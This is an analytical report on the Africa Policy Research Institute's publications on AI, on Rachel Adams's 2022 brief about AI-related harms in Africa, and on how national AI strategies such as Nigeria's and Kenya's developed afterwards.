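# The Africa Policy Research Institute on AI governance and national AI strategies in Africa

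## The institute and what it has published on AI

The Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI) is an independent, nonpartisan think tank with registered offices in Berlin, Germany, and Abuja, Nigeria. Olumide Abimbola, its executive director, founded it as a non-profit in 2021, according to On Think Tanks, an online directory of policy institutes. Its researchers work mainly on climate, minerals, trade and Africa's dealings with outside powers. Only two of its publications deal directly with AI, a policy brief from 2022 and an article from 2024.

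In the launch statement, *Vorstellung von APRI*, Abimbola (2021) promised Germany and the European Union insight into how African governments make policy, and also offered policy options to African stakeholders. The emphasis has since shifted, and APRI's current self-description, *About Us*, states its aim as strengthening African governments in negotiations with foreign partners, wherever those take place. The Abuja office formally opened in 2024, and APRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists 25 staff and 61 publications for that year.

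At launch the institute published policy briefs, commentaries, short analytical articles and briefing notes, in which academics draw lessons for German and EU policymakers from their own research. It has since added longer reports, edited volumes, explainers, interviews and a podcast. APRI takes no positions on policy, so the opinions in each paper are those of its authors, some of whom work elsewhere.

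The public record of APRI's funding is patchy, and none of the sources cited here links money to a paper on AI. APRI's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2022* (2024), the annual accounts for 2022, give revenue of about €1.1 million but name no funders. They put total assets at about €133,000 at the end of 2021, so the institute was small when it did most of its digital work. The Ford Foundation awarded it $430,000 for May 2022 to December 2023 under the grant *For knowledge generation to inform efforts to balance climate action*, and later $700,000, running to March 2027, under *Core support for Climate Action research and engagement with policymakers*. APRI also credits Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, with supporting a map of mineral partnerships, and GIZ, the German development agency, with supporting a series on West African integration. The Mastercard Foundation's *The Africa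 Policy Research Institute (APRI)* lists the institute as a partner and includes digitalisation among its topics, but gives no sum.

Most of APRI's publications on AI concern national strategies and data governance. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, priorities and institutions for AI, usually without the force of law. A ministry can use a strategy to announce a research centre or an ethics committee, but the government still has to pass the budget and write the rules. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scores twenty African countries on a twelve-point rubric. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it.

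Data governance means the rules and institutions that control who may collect, hold, share and use data. It matters for AI because developers train AI systems on data, so a data protection law or an open-data portal can determine whether a local start-up has any to train on.

### The publications

APRI began with three programmes: Economy & Society, Africa's Climate Agenda and Africa's Digital Agenda. Abimbola named e-commerce, digital taxation and the geopolitics of technology as topics for the digital programme, but did not list AI.

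In June 2026, the web feed for APRI's *Africa's Digital Agenda* held six items. The first, published on 18 August 2021, was Joshua Kwesi Aikins's essay on "data extractivism", the idea that outsiders take data from a place much as they once took raw materials. Mustapha Ndajiwo's piece on what the G7's digital tax proposals meant for African countries followed on 3 September. The programme's main survey, Abimbola, Aggad and Ndzendze's *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?* (2021), appeared on 23 September. Two articles on relations with Europe were added in November, one by Neema Iyer on the EU's digital strategy in Africa and one by Ruth Wamuyu on digital taxation. The most recent item, and the only one about AI, is Rachel Adams's *AI in Africa* (2022), published on 30 May 2022.

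The institute no longer has a programme on digital policy. Its annual report for 2024 has no digital chapter and covers e-government under Economy & Society. Its current site lists five programmes: Economy & Society, Just Green Technology Transition, Climate Transitions, Geopolitics & Geoeconomics, and Minerals & Development.

APRI continued some of its digital work under other headings. The first season of its podcast on digitalisation in Africa ended in June 2024, and an index comparing countries' progress in e-government followed in July. APRI returned to AI in a series on BRICS, the bloc around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, which it ran with the University of Johannesburg for the bloc's 2024 summit. APRI's article *The role of artificial intelligence in fostering multifaceted cooperation among BRICS nations* is by Arijit Goswami, a manager at the research firm MarketsandMarkets,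 who argues that the member states could use AI to speed up customs checks, watch sea lanes for pirates and detect cyberattacks. Goswami recommends joint research centres, common ethical rules, shared data and computing infrastructure, and exchanges of skilled staff. The article covers little on African strategies, describing only South Africa's AI policy, in a single sentence.

That list may be incomplete. None of the events, projects and podcasts that APRI put out under its own name between May 2024 and April 2026 has AI in its title. These do not include articles signed by individuals, so another article on AI could be filed under a different programme.

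### *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?*

The programme's later work could build on the 2021 survey, which treats AI as a minor part of a much larger subject. Abimbola wrote the survey with Faten Aggad, then an adviser to the African Union's high representative for relations with the EU, and Bhaso Ndzendze, a head of department at the University of Johannesburg and visiting fellow at APRI.

Abimbola and colleagues define a digital agenda as a country's objectives and methods for using technology across its sectors. They looked for these agendas in three types of source and matched each to a type of goal. National development plans, such as the Gambia's, showed how governments wanted technology to support economic development. Standalone strategies, such as Kenya's Digital Economy Blueprint, covered the digital economy and e-government. For cybersecurity, payments and digital finance, they often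 had to piece the agenda together from scattered documents, as in Ghana.

The review looks more closely at nine countries. Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal have standalone digital strategies, the Gambia, Namibia and Gabon include their digital aims in development plans, and Ghana and Zambia spread theirs over several documents. From this, the review concludes that only a handful of African countries lack any digital policy. It describes itself as the most comprehensive of its kind.

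The conclusion is plausible, but the published evidence is thinner than that description suggests. The reference list contains government documents from eleven of the 55 African countries counted by the African Union. The paper gives no rule for choosing its nine cases and no scheme for comparing the texts, so readers would struggle to retrace how it reached its claim about the whole continent.

They then pick out five priorities that African governments appear to share:

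- **Infrastructure.** More than 30 governments (55%) had procured 3G networks, and more than 20 (36%) had built fibre-optic networks and e-government platforms. The source linked for these counts is an article from February 2011, so they were about ten years old when the survey came out.
- **E-government.** Almost every plan included it. In the United Nations index for 2020 Mauritius came first in Africa and 63rd in the world, and all fourteen African countries in the authors' table had improved since 2018.
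- **Cybersecurity.** Nearly all the plans mentioned it, yet most countries still had no national cybersecurity strategy or data protection law. Senegal had gone further than most on control of data: in June 2021 its president ordered the government to move all state data to national data centres.
- **E-commerce.** Mauritius again led, with 68.4 points out of 100 on a United Nations readiness index, ahead of Tunisia, South Africa and Nigeria. Few bank accounts, missing street addresses and unreliable post held the sector back.
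- **Taxes on digital services.** Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe already had one in some form. Uganda had taxed social media users themselves, which many observers took as an attempt to hamper the opposition.

AI is not among the five, but the introduction states that Africans help to train AI algorithms, "albeit not always consensually", and that African countries supply minerals for digital hardware. AI also comes up in the discussion of Mauritius, whose digital plan envisaged an AI council and AI tools across the public service, and in a reference to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

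The longest passage on AI concerns Egypt. Abimbola and colleagues describe it as the only African country with a national AI strategy, released in July 2021, and outline its plans for AI in government, the economy, training and international debate. The word "only" looks like a mistake, because Adams dates a Mauritian AI strategy to 2018. Mauritius is also one of the countries the 2021 survey covers in most detail.

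The paper is fairly optimistic about how well national strategies fit with continental plans. The African Union Commission's 2020 Digital Transformation Strategy aims at a single digital market by 2030, and its main themes (infrastructure, skills, common rules and cybersecurity) match those the paper found in national documents. The paper considers it harder to connect the national and continental levels, above all through the e-commerce protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, which governments had not yet negotiated at the time.

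The institute is more critical of Europe. In early 2021 the EU earmarked €82.5 million for six African projects, but allotted only 9.6% of it, roughly €8 million, to digitalisation and knowledge sharing. The same amount was to go to a Digital for Development Hub that African countries had not yet approved. The institute sees the EU as having more influence through law than through money. Article 15 of the new agreement between the EU and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states takes wording from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Signatories would therefore have to write new rules and pay to enforce them, when by the institute's reckoning only South Africa had a comparable legal framework.

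They propose a bottom-up approach. Each country should write its agenda with companies and civil society, which most had failed to do (Senegal was an exception). Governments should then harmonise these agendas across the continent, and foreign states and companies should work within the shared agenda. They expect a common approach to save money, attract investors who want large markets, stop countries from undercutting each other on digital taxes, and give citizens a stronger means of holding governments and foreign firms to account.

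One weak step in this argument is the warning that models borrowed from China, the EU, the US and Russia would pull African standards apart. That could happen if different countries borrowed from different partners, but the GDPR clause, the only case examined closely, pushes many African states towards the same rules at once. The objection about who writes the rules and who pays for them remains, because it doesn't depend on whether standards diverge.

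### The webinar of October 2021

APRI and the University of Johannesburg presented the survey at an online event on 20 October 2021. APRI's write-up, *State of Africa's Digital Agenda* (2021), records 48 participants from think tanks, companies, funders, regional bodies and universities. Ndzendze described the method there as content analysis combined with triangulation, in which the team checked several types of source against one another.

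The panel broadly accepted the findings and worried more about delivery. Aliyu Aboki, who headed the West African assembly of telecommunications regulators, pointed to weak state capacity, competing priorities and low literacy. Treasure Maphanga, a former African Union trade director, warned that the free trade area would not solve every problem and asked for support for small firms. Alison Gillwald, executive director of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, spoke most directly about AI. She said countries could not build broadband or AI on infrastructure that already had gaps while ignoring the continent's exclusion from the global data economy.

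The discussion also gave more attention to data than the survey had. According to the summary of the debate, African countries hand raw data to digital platform owners and then pay for the intelligence those companies produce from it. The suggested remedy was to build local capacity to collect, analyse and sell data. The two hosts considered a follow-up study of how priorities differed between Africa's regional economic communities, but none appears in the digital programme's feed.

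### The 2022 brief and the response to APRI's work

Adams wrote *AI in Africa* from outside the institute. At the time she was principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, Gillwald's organisation, where she directed the AI4D Africa Just AI Centre. She also led the Global Index on Responsible AI, which was set up to compare countries' policies. Her paper is APRI's Policy Brief No. 8, and the 2021 survey is No. 3.

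The first part of the brief covers Africa's role in the production of AI and six areas of concern, including digital identity systems and foreign influence. The second reviews the AI strategies and related policies that African governments had produced by early 2022, and examines how far EU law could serve as a guide. The third makes recommendations to African policymakers.

There is little evidence that anyone used either paper. ECDPM, a European think tank that works on relations between Europe and Africa, cites the 2021 survey in a 2022 briefing note. The citation shows that specialists in the same field knew of the survey, but not that a ministry acted on it. There is no known published reply to the survey or the brief, and no known government document that credits either with a change of policy.

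APRI reports 2,700 downloads of policy briefs in 2024 but does not break them down by title. Its three most visited publications that year dealt with the Lobito railway corridor, Ghana's elections and South Africa's coalition government, and none of the 21 headlines in its list of media coverage concerns AI or digital policy. The brief was two years old by then, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people read it when it was new.

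## Foreign dependence and the harms of AI in Africa

In the 2022 brief, Adams argues that Africa already helps to make AI, because the industry draws natural resources, labour and skills from the region. Most of the gains go to large technology firms in the Global North and China, and to people who can afford smart speakers and smart cars. The products those firms sell in Africa do not necessarily serve national development goals, and some deepen the exclusion of women and other groups. She concludes that governments should build up local AI capacity.

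Adams begins with what Africa supplies, which is unusual. Conversations about AI and Africa often begin with what the continent lacks, such as capital, data and expertise, as Gagliardone (2026) complains in *Flows Before Borders*.

Her definition of AI makes that possible because it covers the whole AI life cycle, from the raw materials and labour behind the hardware and datasets to the design, use and review of finished systems. Including mining and data labelling makes Africa a supplier as well as a customer, whereas a definition limited to models would have made Africa in 2022 look mostly like a customer.

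The definition is less precise because it also includes "broader data-driven systems", including digital ID and biometric schemes. Under it, a clerk who checks a fingerprint against a stored print may be using AI even if none of the software was trained on data. Readers then can't tell from the word "AI" whether a harm came from a model, a database or a badly written contract, and each needs a different remedy.

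The evidence for the argument is uneven. The brief names no mineral and gives no figure for what Africa supplies. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, adds that foreign companies have done most of the mining of Africa's critical minerals and that the trade has fuelled conflict in central Africa. For the gains, Adams relies on a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Africa's projected growth was too small to appear in the chart she reproduces, but a forecast is weak evidence of who has profited. Okolo gives the more recent figure that African start-ups received $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the venture capital invested in AI companies worldwide, compared with 81.2% for the United States. This measures investment rather than profit, but it also supports the argument.

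These facts support local capacity as the remedy only if the harms come largely from foreign control. The brief's own cases support that only in part.

### Digital ID and South Africa's social grants

Governments and companies adopt digital ID to cut fraud, run services more cheaply and protect customers from identity theft. The danger is that whoever runs the system holds data that people cannot change, such as a face or a fingerprint, and can link it to other records. Adams gives the example of MTC, Namibia's leading telecoms company, which was introducing biometric checks for its customers and could have combined the biometric data with location data. She found little public information about who would have access, but she reports no misuse.

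The harm has already happened in South Africa. In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) gave Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), a subsidiary of the company Net1, a five-year contract worth R10 billion to pay the country's social grants. Torkelson's *Deductions from social grants* describes how CPS staff recorded each person's identity number, phone number and fingerprints, opened an account at Grindrod Bank and issued a debit card. Other Net1 subsidiaries then sold loans, insurance, airtime and electricity to the same people and collected payment from those accounts. In the same minute that one woman's grant arrived, R150 was deducted for a loan, R63 for insurance and R100 for airtime. A young mother who was due R350 for her child had 26 cents left.

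The contract allowed CPS to use the data only to pay grants. Mail & Guardian's *Serge Belamant, Sassa and the 'war chest' of poor people* (2017), an investigation by the journalism centre amaBhungane, describes how, in practice, a salesperson put the grant card into a reader, the customer pressed a finger on the sensor, and the machine printed her grant income. A rival lender would have asked for bank statements and proof of address. Net1's chairman, Serge Belamant, denied under oath that CPS shared the data with other Net1 companies, and Net1 argued that it served people the banks ignored.

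Adams describes the main mechanism correctly but overstates two points. She writes that Net1 had the data of about 18 million people and used it to target "these people" with offers. TechCentral reports roughly 10 million Grindrod accounts, some of them in the names of parents and guardians who received grants for children, so Net1 had far fewer than 18 million potential borrowers.

She also writes that a series of court cases showed unethical data sharing, but the main rulings were about other questions. The Constitutional Court declared the contract invalid in 2014 because of a late change to the tender. In May 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that a debit order on a recipient's account was "payment of a legitimate debt", as TimesLIVE's *Debit orders against social grant beneficiaries* (2017) reported. In *The Black Sash Trust & others v The CEO* (2018), the Supreme Court of Appeal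 then found that an appeal had no reasonable prospects of success.

Very little of this harm came from AI. Adams calls the system "AI-driven" and writes that it was later to include more advanced AI analytics, but the article she links, Daily Maverick's *Glitch in the system*, doesn't mention AI. In the article, Lynette Maart, national director of the human rights group Black Sash, blames a monopoly that knew when grants would arrive and shared recipients' data with its subsidiaries.

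Biometrics played a part. SASSA's late demand for monthly biometric checks shut out the rival bidder, and fingerprints made it quicker to sign people up for loans. But according to Torkelson, CPS virtually abandoned the voice checks it had promised, so the roughly 60% of recipients who used cash machines or shops drew their grants without monthly verification. Net1 could lend safely without software to predict who would repay, because it could take its money first. A company with a paper register and the same control over payments could have done much of the same damage.

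The Post Office took over the payments in 2018, a remedy that also didn't involve AI. Recipients got a special account meant to protect grants from immediate deductions. The number of pay points fell from 10,000 to just over 1,000, so many people had to spend more on travel.

South Africa has since automated more of the decision about who gets a grant. For the Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic, software compares applicants' identity numbers with tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, as Polity's *Social grants and the future of digital payments in South Africa* (2026) explains. Banks under contract also check recipients' income, according to Daily Maverick's *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (2026). The government plans more biometric checks and data surveillance, although IEJ's *Going After the Gogos* (2025) finds that officials and predatory third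 parties commit most grant fraud. A wrong match can leave someone without the grant, so these systems are a better example of harm from automation than Net1 was, even if the matching involves no machine learning.

### Facial recognition and deleted posts

Facial recognition can harm people both when it makes mistakes and when it works as intended. Adams warns that systems trained on faces from outside Africa misread African faces, and that police can use the technology to track people's movements and associations. Her example of misreading is Vumacam, a South African company that was building a camera network with Danish software.

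She treats the errors as proven. The usual evidence is a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also cites this test. But the test measured how well commercial software guessed a person's gender, and none of the systems was built in Africa. The results are a good reason to test Vumacam's cameras, but they don't show how often the cameras identify the wrong person.

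Adams writes that Huawei's facial recognition was used in Uganda "in the 2020 elections" to find and arrest supporters of the opposition leader Bobi Wine, but the election was held in January 2021. *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda's Lethal Clampdown* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) records that police arrested Wine on 18 November 2020, two months before the vote. Security forces killed 54 people while suppressing the protests that followed his arrest.

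The rest of her account is mostly accurate. Police confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them trace some of the more than 836 suspects they arrested, according to a Quartz Africa report copied in the AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020). A police spokesman had already said in 2019 that the system included facial recognition, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. It is unclear how many arrests came from the software and how many from the system's 522 operators. Segun and colleagues do not make this distinction when they write that the cameras helped police catch all 836.

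A 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation separately alleged that Huawei engineers helped Ugandan officials hack Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts. Huawei and the Ugandan government denied it, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech*. Even if true, the allegation wouldn't support the claim about facial recognition, because it concerns hacking.

The brief also dates Nigeria's ban on Twitter to 2020, but it lasted from 5 June 2021 to 13 January 2022, or 222 days, according to measurements in NetBlocks' *Twitter restricted in Nigeria after deletion of president's tweet* (2021). Twitter had deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened to treat people in the country's east "in the language they understand", which Global Voices (2021) explained as an allusion to the civil war of 1967 to 1970. Adams sees the episode as a foreign company meddling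 in politics it barely understands. One could equally argue that Twitter was right to remove a threat of violence from a head of state. She also offers no evidence that an algorithm selected the post.

Her broader point about moderation is stronger. Social media companies filter posts automatically but employ few people who know African languages and politics, so they can miss incitement and delete harmless posts. Stanford HAI's *Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices* reports that activists partly blame the neglect of moderation in Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages for the violence that followed a murder in the country. Segun and colleagues add that in 2020 Meta's moderation algorithm wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa.

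### Click work and gig work

Click work consists of small paid online tasks, such as labelling images, that supply training data for AI. Workers generally bid for tasks, earn very little per item and often have to look at violent material, without normal labour protections. Adams compares this with multinationals' earlier search for cheap factory labour. Her main African example is Dadaab, a refugee camp in eastern Kenya with about a quarter of a million residents, where tents full of computers were set up for the work. The example comes from a single piece of journalism, and she gives no figures for pay or for how many refugees took part.

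Gig workers for companies such as Uber and Bolt Food instead work through an app that tracks them all day and nudges their behaviour, and the company offers them little or no insurance, healthcare or paid leave. The lack of benefits results from how companies classify workers and what the law allows, not from the software. Adams cites a Mercy Corps study of Kenya, Tanzania and Ethiopia that recommended labour protections and an emergency fund for the sector. The early national strategies paid little attention to either group.

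*AI and the African Gig Economy*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, finds that data annotators and platform workers in Kenya and Nigeria have insecure jobs and limited protection because employment law was not written for digital labour.

By 2025 there was also concern that the jobs would disappear. Segun and colleagues fear that AI will let firms in rich countries bring outsourced digital work home, and they report that a chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has already affected call-centre staffing. They note that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and that outsourcing brings Ghana about $200 million. A government that raises labour standards for click work therefore has to consider whether clients will move the work elsewhere or automate it, and neither paper estimates how likely that is.

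### Foreign firms and data extraction

Foreign influence is the last of the brief's six concerns. Adams says China is by far the largest exporter of AI to Africa and notes that 40 of 54 African countries had joined its Belt and Road Initiative by May 2021. Cloud computing needs so much land, power, water and skill that few local companies can compete with Amazon or Huawei. The money these firms bring can also make governments reluctant to regulate them.

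Joshua Kwesi Aikins, who helped develop the idea for APRI, had made a related argument about data in *Sucht zuerst das digitale Königreich* (2021). His example is Zipline, a US company that delivers medicines by drone in Ghana. Under a four-year contract from 2019, Ghana would pay Zipline at least $12.5 million but own none of the infrastructure, and Zipline would keep the operational data and the improved piloting algorithms. Aikins concludes that apparent "leapfrogging", or skipping a stage of development, can turn out to be a laboratory in which a foreign firm learns at public expense.

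This explains how a country can pay for a useful service and still become more dependent, which Adams mostly assumes. But Aikins doesn't estimate what the flight data are worth or what it would have cost Ghana to build its own service. He also says the drones made Covid testing much faster. His objection is therefore best read as an objection to the contract terms, since Ghana could have asked for a share of the data and still used the drones.

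He would go further and put such data under public ownership or strict public control. Uganda is a difficult case for that proposal because the state bought the cameras and its police used them against the opposition. Local ownership doesn't guarantee protection either. MTC and Vumacam are African companies, and SASSA, a South African agency, wrote the contract that Net1 exploited. More local capacity might keep profits and skills in Africa, but people would still need protection from their own governments and companies.

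Adams acknowledges that AI brings benefits. Her examples include Kenyan tools that help farmers find equipment and decide when to sow, groups of young data scientists in Lagos, and the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering that supports African machine learning talent. She also acknowledges that foreign investment can bring benefits. Amazon's planned site in Cape Town was on land that Khoi and San communities contest, but it came with a promise of 8,000 direct and 13,000 indirect jobs when South Africa's unemployment rate was 46.6% on the broader definition. She calls this "a compelling counter-argument".

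The number of foreign investors has grown since then. Okolo reports that Huawei has pledged over $400 million for African data centres and 5G labs, and that the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion AI plan for the continent in November 2025. A British-led programme worth £80 million has produced few updates since 2023, and the United States has cut back its aid. Okolo sees opportunities in this competition, along with risks of debt, political instability and closer ties to authoritarian states. She advises spreading contracts across several partners, which is probably more practical in the short term than replacing them.

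### Risks the brief leaves out

Adams finished her brief six months before the release of ChatGPT, so it has little on generative AI. Segun, Adams and colleagues cover much more in their 2025 safety paper, including voice cloning in mobile money scams, sexual deepfakes, armed drones, unreliable medical and teaching tools, and electronic waste. They also cite an OpenAI report about a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned the organisation's accounts.

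Like the brief, the paper is somewhat loose about what counts as AI. It cites disinformation around the 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example of manipulated public opinion, but that disinformation didn't require AI. A heading mentions "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about weapons, mercenaries and extremist groups, and doesn't discuss advanced AI systems that escape human control.

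Its best-known figure, from Adams's Global Index on Responsible AI, is that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A country qualified with evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by non-state groups, so some could qualify even if their governments had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three. The data cover November 2021 to November 2023 and so miss the African Union's 2024 strategy, which calls for safety standards and an annual safety conference. The figure fairly reflects a slow start, but it is too old to describe the situation in 2026.

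Segun and colleagues propose a human rights approach to AI policy, public education, a yearly African Union forum, and an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages. They also want an African AI safety institute, which the continent did not have when they wrote. The institute would test locally developed models and study regional risks, but it would have to secure computing power before it could evaluate the most advanced foreign models.

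## How the early national AI strategies were judged, and what followed

When Adams wrote her brief in early 2022, she had few African AI strategies to review. She covered the strategies of Mauritius and Egypt, an unfinished policy from Rwanda, and the Smart Africa Blueprint, a model strategy for the whole continent. Nigeria and Kenya did not yet have AI strategies.

### The four documents in the brief

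Mauritius published Africa's first AI strategy in 2018, as the report of a national working group. The strategy gave priority to manufacturing, healthcare, financial technology and agriculture, and also proposed using AI in ports and to save energy. The working group recommended training, research funding, data protection, open data platforms and an AI ethics committee.

Egypt's strategy followed in July 2021, according to Adams. It has four pillars: AI in government, AI for development goals, education and research, and a leading role in regional and international cooperation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, data, infrastructure, and an ecosystem of institutions, start-ups and skilled people. Adams praises the focus on development but doubts whether the strategy will address mass surveillance and censorship by the Egyptian state.

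Rwanda's policy had six priority areas, which its drafters sorted into enablers, accelerators and safeguards. Adams describes the policy as unfinished, but her summary lists Rwanda among the countries that had already published one.

Smart Africa, which African heads of state set up in 2013, wrote its 2021 Blueprint with the South African government. The Blueprint's five pillars are skills, infrastructure, regulation, networks of public and private bodies, and turning research into products that can attract investors. Ghana later aligned its strategy with the Blueprint, according to Onunwa and Shehu.

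Her descriptions of the Egyptian and Mauritian documents match the summaries in the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which reviews both. The Kenyan strategy lists the same pillars and enablers for Egypt, and describes the same emphasis on skills, regulation and particular sectors for Mauritius.

Adams thinks these frameworks could do much to protect personal data and build local AI industries that depend less on foreign firms. She also credits them, especially Egypt's, with trying to stop automation from replacing workers wholesale. But she finds too little in them on the rights of click workers and gig workers, and thinks they do too little about fake news, the removal of social media posts, facial recognition, and harm to environmental and cultural rights.

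The verdict is plausible but hard to check, because Adams describes what each document prioritises and then judges them as a group. She quotes no passage on facial recognition or labour, so readers can't tell whether a strategy left out these subjects or covered them poorly. Her optimism about data protection depends on laws and regulators that a strategy can only recommend.

In the brief's summary, she claims that Egypt's strategy shows why governments should refuse unfavourable foreign agreements for AI that doesn't fit their development priorities, but the brief doesn't appear to support this lesson. Her section on Egypt mentions no such agreement, and the fourth pillar she describes there promotes bilateral deals and partnerships. The Kenyan summary also presents international cooperation as one of the strategy's aims. Egypt has since worked with IBM and Huawei on AI projects. It may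 have negotiated good terms, but the brief gives no example of a bad agreement that Egypt turned down. Ghana's drone contract suggests that the advice may still be sound.

### Nigeria's strategy

Nigeria's communications ministry held a four-day drafting workshop in April 2024, released a draft that August and published the final strategy in September 2025. Nigeria's entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), describes a five-year plan with five pillars: infrastructure, an ecosystem of firms and talent, adoption across the economy, ethics, and governance. The draft, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), has the same pillars, so it gives a reasonable idea of the measures behind them.

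The draft treats workers mainly as people who might lose their jobs. It cites a World Economic Forum forecast that the world would lose 83 million jobs and gain 69 million over five years, and proposes retraining, tailored unemployment benefits, job sharing and shorter hours. None of the initiatives under its five pillars covers click work or gig work. Adams found the same gap in the earlier documents, but it matters more here because the plan is meant to have young Nigerians supply labour to the global AI industry.

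On surveillance, the ministry recognises a conflict between personal privacy and the state's wish for data. It suggests studying citizens' attitudes before writing privacy policy, and its initiatives set no limits on facial recognition. Olumide Babalola, who works on data protection, called the draft a "diminution of privacy" in the full title of a public response, *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. Of the six risks the ministry assessed, it rated only public distrust over bias and privacy as "extreme".

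Nigeria is more specific about women. It aims to teach AI skills to at least 70% of its workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women. But a quota doesn't address Adams's objection to retraining schemes, which was that women who do most of the housework have little time to attend. The overall target also looks unrealistic, because the government's main technology training programme aims for three million people in four years, a small part of that age group.

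Funding is the plan's weakest point. The draft's implementation chapter has only four headings, on coordination, milestones, monitoring and funding, with no text beneath them. The OECD's entry for the final version lists a monitoring mechanism but does not describe it. In October 2025, Onunwa and Shehu found no explicit budget. They report that two UN agencies, Meta, Google and Microsoft together provided $3.5 million for the initial rollout in 2024.

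Staff of the same companies are listed as contributors to Nigeria's strategy. The contributor list in the final version of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, hosted by NCAIR, Nigeria's national AI centre, has 151 entries. By affiliation, 22 of them are staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Huawei, and Huawei has the most, with seven. Adams worried that foreign investment makes governments reluctant to regulate, and these firms' staff are listed as contributors to the plan for regulating them. Their presence does not prove that they shaped the text, and Nigerian academics are also well represented.

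Nigeria's strategy promises an independent AI regulator, an ethics expert group and a national framework for managing risk. Nobody can enforce the ethics rules until Nigeria creates the regulator and gives it legal powers. Doing so would take the country well beyond the 2022 documents.

Nigeria has made more progress on local technology. In 2025 it launched N-ATLAS, a language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, notes that Nigeria is concentrating on good data and specialised models because the largest models cost too much to train. This is close to the local capacity that Adams wanted.

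### Kenya's strategy

Kenya launched its strategy on 27 March 2025 with an implementation budget of 152 billion shillings, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (2025). Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance, skills, investment and ethics are supporting themes.

The Government of Kenya names several of Adams's concerns in its list of public worries, which includes biased systems, surveillance, job losses and "data colonialism" by large foreign technology companies. People interviewed for the strategy complained that these companies had disproportionate influence and took opportunities from smaller firms.

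They also raised click work, saying that many Kenyans in AI were stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation. The strategy concludes from this that workers need better routes to promotion, whereas Adams was asking for labour rights. Promotion would help some workers, but someone would still have to label the data, and it would not improve the pay or treatment of whoever does the job next.

The commitment on surveillance is similarly limited. The government promises safeguards against "unauthorised surveillance", which leaves open what it may authorise for itself. Official systems can also do serious harm, as Uganda's cameras did, and security is one of the sectors where the government wants more AI.

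The strategy repeats UNESCO's finding that women are significantly underrepresented in Kenyan AI, and notes that fewer women than men use the internet. It also sets separate goals and performance indicators for equity and inclusion. Recognising the gap in access is an improvement on a simple training quota, because women without an internet connection can't take online courses.

Sources disagree about whether Kenya has the money. Onunwa and Shehu write that the government "committed" the 152 billion shillings, about $1.1 billion, and call it one of the largest AI budgets in Africa. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes the same sum as a cost that the government has not yet fully worked out how to finance. Germany, the EU, Canada and Britain supported the drafting, although interviewees complained that donors coordinated poorly.

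Kenya had no AI law when the strategy came out, and the strategy itself is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* points out. A 2023 bill from the Robotics Society of Kenya had failed to win meaningful support. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) sees the lack of responsive regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI well, which suggests that clearer rules would benefit companies as well as citizens. The *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) lists digital infrastructure first among its measures, starting with data centres.

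### How many countries have a strategy

The OECD lists 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026. Besides the five discussed so far, they are Tunisia, Ghana, Benin, Senegal, Zimbabwe, Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho and Libya. This is under a third of the African Union's 55 members, but several times the number Adams could review.

Even this count is uncertain, because the OECD lists Zimbabwe twice among the adopters and puts Lesotho under both "adopted" and "under development". Other sources give different dates and sometimes a different status:

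| Country | OECD | Onunwa and Shehu, October 2025 | Yilma and Wodajo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 2020 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Rwanda | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Ghana | 2023 | Plan for 2023–2033 | 2022 |
| Algeria | 2024 | December 2024 | 2021 |
| Mauritania | 2024 | Draft, not adopted | Not listed |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 and 2026 | Still drafting | Not listed |
| Lesotho | 2025, also "under development" | Second draft | Not listed |

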